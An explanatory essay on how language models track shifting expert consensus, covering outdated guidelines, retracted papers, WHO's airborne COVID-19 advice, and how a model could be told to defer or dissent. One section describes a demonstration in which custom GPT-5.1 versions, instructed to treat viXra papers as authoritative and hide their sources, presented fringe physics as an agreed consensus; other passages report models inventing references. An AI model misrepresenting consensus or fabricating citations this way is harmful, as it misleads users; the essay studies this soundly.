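Outdated advice accounted for only a minority of the incomplete answers. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, and more often left out a condition, gave the wrong strength of recommendation or applied the advice to the wrong patients. Outdated content was most common when a guideline update changed how strongly a treatment was recommended (10.7% of answers) and least common when it added something new (3.0%). A plausible reason is that changing "recommended" to "may be considered" leaves most of the old sentence intact.

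Full inclusion is a demanding standard, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to meet it far more often than it gave clinically incorrect advice. But omissions can still matter. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, a sample weighted towards difficult cases, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect. Telling the model to prioritise the revised evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% but didn't significantly increase the share of complete answers.

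An outdated recommendation is harder to catch when the model gives convincing evidence for it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may support old cancer advice with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. A reader who checked the cited trial would find that it exists and that the model reported it accurately.

### Papers that journals have withdrawn

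A journal retracts a paper when it finds that the results can't be trusted, usually because of error or misconduct. A retraction is hard for a model to learn because other papers, news reports and encyclopedia entries may have repeated the finding for years, and few of their authors go back to correct them.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, well before the models' cutoffs. Without web access, GPT-OSS-120B described 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, its detailed explanation was usually wrong. The prompt may have lowered these scores, because it asked for an answer about each paper "from its title and abstract". Many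 replies stated only that the text contained no sign of a retraction, so the models may have used just that text and not their training memory.

When Thelwall gave the models the full text of tens of thousands of sound papers, they wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of their usable answers. Thelwall's conclusion that readers can safely ignore such claims is slightly too strong. If one paper in 1,000 has been retracted, and a model flags 15% of those and 0.11% of the rest, then among a million papers it would flag 150 retracted ones and about 1,100 sound ones. A flagged paper would then have a 12% chance of being retracted, up from 0.1%, so it is worth taking a minute to check the journal's website. A paper the model doesn't flag would be almost as likely to have been retracted as any other paper.

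Products with web access did better, though not well. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. ChatGPT 5 answered all five correctly for eight papers and Claude for seven. Three tools marketed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none. When asked only for an overview of a paper's subject, the tools included the retracted paper without a warning for 2 to 8 of the 15 papers. The tested versions are now old, and 15 papers is a small sample.

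An assistant can be right to mention a retracted paper. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took conclusions from 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. Naming the paper was the right answer, as long as the chatbot added that the journal had withdrawn it. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and gave a warning in just over 60% of those. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever found the paper and invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. Retractions are also about the easiest corrections to find, because the journal publishes a notice naming the paper and stating plainly that the result no longer stands, whereas most changes in expert opinion come with no such notice.

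### How official advice on airborne COVID-19 changed

The World Health Organization (WHO) took almost two years to add airborne spread to its official description of how COVID-19 is transmitted. The first two entries below come from *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a study of infection-control science in the pandemic. The entries on masks and ventilation come from *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, and the last two come from the McGuinness Institute's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2024).

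| Date | What the WHO said |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2020 | The director-general calls the virus airborne, then corrects himself and says he meant droplets or respiratory transmission |
| 28 March 2020 | A "fact check" on Twitter states that COVID-19 is "NOT airborne" |
| December 2020 | The WHO recommends wider use of masks by the public |
| Early 2021 | It begins to discuss ventilation |
| December 2021 | It adds airborne transmission to its official document |
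| November 2022 | Its chief scientist says it should have acknowledged this much earlier on the evidence it had |

A careful reader in March 2020 could have seen that the flat denial of airborne spread went beyond the evidence, though nobody could have been sure that the virus commonly spread this way. According to *How did we get here*, a history of research on droplets and aerosols, the WHO and other agencies already accepted airborne spread during certain medical procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's airway. The dispute was about how often it happened elsewhere. The virus was only a few months old, so the lack of studies showing airborne spread was weak evidence against it.

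By July 2020 a reader could also have known that experts disagreed, because 239 scientists had backed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. By early 2021 the WHO's own advice had begun to shift towards ventilation, which matters mainly if the virus stays in the air, but its official description of transmission didn't change until the end of the year. According to Medical Brief's *Why did it take 2 years for WHO to admit that COVID*, the new description included infection by inhaling particles that pass through the air at short range. For most of 2021, a model that repeated only the official description would have been behind the WHO's own advice.

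May Chu, an epidemiologist quoted in Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), said that the WHO tends to be conservative to avoid putting out information that later proves wrong. That is a fair defence of waiting to announce that the virus was airborne, but a poor one of the message in March that it was not, which was just as definite a claim. The March message also had a practical purpose, because protective equipment was scarce and the WHO thought some countries were being too cautious. Official advice often combines a judgement about the facts with a judgement about what people should do, and a model can report what people are advised to do without treating it as proof of the facts.

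*Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* argues that opponents of the airborne theory were wrong, but that most of them held their view sincerely because they trusted randomised trials much more than evidence about how particles move. A model trained to rank trials above all other evidence could make the same mistake.

### How easily can someone build a fringe expert?

The WHO's doubters included aerosol scientists, but most people who reject an established scientific view have much weaker grounds. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set out to show how easily someone could make a model present fringe physics as settled. They call it "malignment" when someone spreads misleading views using the methods developers use to correct a model's behaviour.

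They built two custom versions of ChatGPT on GPT-5.1, one about gravitational waves and one about the fine-structure constant, a number that describes the strength of electromagnetism. Without retraining the model, they gave each version ten papers from viXra, a website for papers outside the scientific mainstream, and told it to treat them as authoritative. They also told it not to compare the papers with mainstream work or give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject.

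Two physicists then scored answers to eleven questions, each out of ten. The ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9, while the fringe versions scored close to zero, with an average of 1.4 on gravitational waves. One question was whether the fine-structure constant can be derived from the best way to pack spheres. The fringe version's answer was yes, and ChatGPT's was that such attempts remain conjecture. The physicists said that there is no known connection.

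Its longer answers also described a consensus that didn't exist. One began with the claim that authors "across the literature" agree that the constant follows from a deeper law, when the literature was the ten papers the model had been given. Those papers derive the constant from knots in space, vibrating lattices, chaos theory and the golden ratio, among other things. The authors agree that there is an explanation, but their explanations are unrelated, and one predicts a slightly wrong value. The model listed the papers as though they supported one another, whereas a physicist would take their differences as a sign that the number is easy to reproduce by coincidence.

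The ordinary version of ChatGPT largely agreed with the experts, so the study doesn't show that it falls for fringe science by itself. The altered versions followed their instructions and had no internet access. The test also had only eleven questions, and the physicists who marked the answers had chosen both the questions and the papers. Collins and colleagues call their work a demonstration, and it succeeds as one. A company or government could build a fluent assistant with a hidden set of approved sources, and a user without training in physics would be unlikely to notice.

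Collins and colleagues also make the broader point that scientists learn from colleagues which papers to ignore, while models have only the text. The team asked several models to write up an invented discovery involving a neutron star of ten solar masses and a black hole of 1,000. Only one or two noted that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that the LIGO detectors couldn't have picked up the black hole. The prompt asked the models to write a paper, not to check the physics, so they may have known more than they wrote.

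### When there is no settled view to report

Even finding out what experts think can require a series of choices. Physicists have argued for decades about why certain materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) measured how opinion has shifted. They began with 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year. They then used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to score each paper from 0 to 5 on its support for nine possible mechanisms. About 5,400 papers supported at least one.

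The leading explanation of superconductivity depended on the date and the material. Early papers mostly attributed it to interactions between electrons and vibrations in the material. After physicists discovered a family of copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s, support spread to several rival explanations, many of them still disputed. Copper-based materials dominate the literature, so a simple count of papers would mostly reflect what physicists think about those.

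The choice of weights changed the picture again. In one analysis, the researchers multiplied each paper's score by its citations and by a factor that favours newer research methods:

$$O_i^* = Z \times O_i\,C_i \times \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} e^{-0.05\,(2026 - t_j)}$$

$O_i$ is the paper's support for a mechanism, $C_i$ is its number of citations, $N_i$ is the number of methods it uses, and $t_j$ is the year each method appeared. Z only rescales the results. Suppose one paper supports mechanism X with a score of 4, has 100 citations and uses a method from 1986. Another supports mechanism Y with a score of 3, has 50 citations and uses a method from 2016.

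| Weighting | Support for X | Support for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 4 | 3 |
| Score and citations | 400 | 150 |
| Score, citations and age of method | 54 | 91 |

The same two papers favour X under the first two rules and Y under the third. In the real data, the weighting raised support for explanations based on patterns of electric charge in copper-based materials, and for a magnetic explanation in another family of materials. None of these rules is obviously correct. Citations measure influence, but some papers are cited in order to criticise them. New methods are often more precise, but a method's age is only a rough guide to its quality.

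The results changed little when the researchers reworded the prompts or used other OpenAI models, though they checked this on only 50 papers. This shows that the models read the papers consistently, but not that the majority view is right, and the researchers warn that citation patterns don't necessarily reflect scientific truth. A model that uses the phrase "most physicists think" should therefore be able to identify which physicists, materials and dates it is referring to.

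### What developers and governments ask for

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should treat expert opinion, and they differ most over how much weight to give official sources.

In its constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government positions. In the Model Spec, the equivalent document for ChatGPT, OpenAI asks the model to be objective by default. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. xAI published a system prompt in May 2025 that told its chatbot Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

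A United States executive order of July 2025 sets a standard for language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The wording of these rules would have mattered in March 2020. Under Anthropic's rule, a model could have said that the WHO's denial was too confident. OpenAI's rule would probably have led a model to report the WHO's view first, and also the aerosol scientists' view if the model counted them as a reliable source. xAI's prompt would have encouraged doubt about the WHO. That doubt was justified in this case, but the prompt would encourage the same doubt about the WHO's advice on measles vaccines. The executive order would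 have required the model to admit uncertainty, since the information was plainly incomplete.

All four leave the hardest judgement to the model. People in a scientific dispute disagree about which sources are "reliable" and which reasoning is "sound", and these phrases give no criteria for deciding. The order also doesn't specify who decides whether an answer is true if an agency and a developer disagree. A written rule only states an aim, and whether a model follows it depends on its training. A model meant to match its confidence to the evidence can still be overconfident.

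### Should a model defer to experts?

The main argument for deference is that most dissent from expert opinion is wrong. Suppose experts are right about 950 of 1,000 settled claims, and a model disputes an impressive 60% of the 50 mistaken claims but also 10% of the correct ones. It raises 30 good objections and 95 bad ones. Even if it replaces every mistaken claim it disputes with a correct one, it gets 885 claims right, compared with 950 if it had repeated the experts. With 60% of the mistaken claims disputed, independent judgement improves accuracy only if the model disputes fewer than about 3% of the correct ones.

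Thelwall's study suggests that some models are far from this standard. When asked whether published papers had clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in every journal tested, and GPT-OSS-120B for between 58% and 95%. Thelwall checked the claims for 30 papers and found two that pointed to plausible, substantive problems. Newer models may be much better, but a developer should confirm that a model rarely raises false objections before trusting it to overrule experts.

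Supporters of independent judgement can reply that an average doesn't settle a particular case. A model might have evidence that a large trial came out after the guideline, or that a journal has retracted the study the guideline relied on. Either fact would make an error much more likely than the usual 5%. This reply seems right, but it supports only a narrow kind of independence. A model has good reason to depart from official advice when it can cite something specific that the experts hadn't seen or hadn't answered, and much less reason when it has only an argument that seems persuasive.

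The other argument for deference is about scale. A doctor with an eccentric theory affects a few hundred patients, while a model can repeat the same mistake to millions of people in a day. But a deferential model also repeats the experts' mistakes to millions, and may make those mistakes last longer. If doctors, journalists and students all get the official view from their assistants, they will hear fewer objections to it, and what they write will look like further support for it. Consulting several models wouldn't correct this, because models tend to make the same errors.

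Another argument for independence is that official bodies take time to change their minds. How much this matters depends on how often they are wrong. Of the 1,535 Cochrane questions with more than one review, 512 (a third) changed verdict. But researchers mostly update a review when they have something new to add, and those 512 are under 4% of all the questions in the collection. The most common change was from "not enough evidence" to a verdict. An assistant that repeated the older review would have been unhelpfully cautious on those questions, but it wouldn't have told anyone the opposite of the truth.

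Defenders of official bodies can also argue that much of the delay is useful, because it gives other researchers time to find mistakes in a new result before doctors act on it. Some of the surprising papers that a model would have accepted if it trusted new results immediately have since been retracted. This is a strong reason not to change a recommendation because of one new study, but it doesn't justify leaving the study out of an answer.

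Much of the disagreement goes away if a model decides separately what to say and what to recommend. It can recommend the dose in the current guideline and still mention that a later trial found a lower dose just as effective. The right recommendation also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. In spring 2020, someone who thought there was only a 20% chance that the virus spread through the air still had good reason to open a window. But stopping a prescribed medicine because of a 20% chance that the guideline is wrong could be dangerous.

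### Stating the consensus, its date and the evidence against it

A model can avoid much of the choice between deference and dissent by telling the user what the experts hold, when they last said so and what has appeared since. In July 2020, an answer about COVID-19 might have read:

"The WHO advises that the virus spreads mainly through droplets and close contact. This month 239 scientists argued that it also spreads through the air indoors. The question is unsettled, but ventilation is cheap and may help."

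This would have been accurate at the time whichever side turned out to be right. A reader who found it a year later could also have seen that it was old.

If a model attaches an objection to every statement, readers will think that settled questions are open. An answer can leave out objections that shouldn't change anyone's confidence, such as ten viXra papers with ten unrelated derivations, unless the user asks about them. A user's doubts are not evidence against a consensus either. But a retraction, a new trial or a formal disagreement among specialists in the subject usually deserves a sentence.

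GPT-5 did poorly on the years of past guidelines, which suggests that a model should take dates from the documents rather than from memory. The omissions that Zeng and colleagues found suggest that it should also check that its summary keeps the conditions, such as which patients the advice covers.

Judging the strength of the evidence may be even harder. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models to grade the support for medical claims on a four-level scale, from high to very low, and their grades were no better than chance. Linear probes had a median score of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but they relied largely on the wording of the claims and didn't carry over to other medical topics or grading systems.

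The test was partly unfair to the models. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, and the "correct" grade for each depended on how the trial's automated quality score ranked within the collection. A model that saw only the claim could not know that ranking, and neither could a doctor. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a model's own label of "strong" or "weak" evidence. Many guidelines publish a grade for each recommendation, and a model can quote that grade with its date. Where there is no grade, it can describe the evidence, such as two large trials or one small study, so that a reader can check it.
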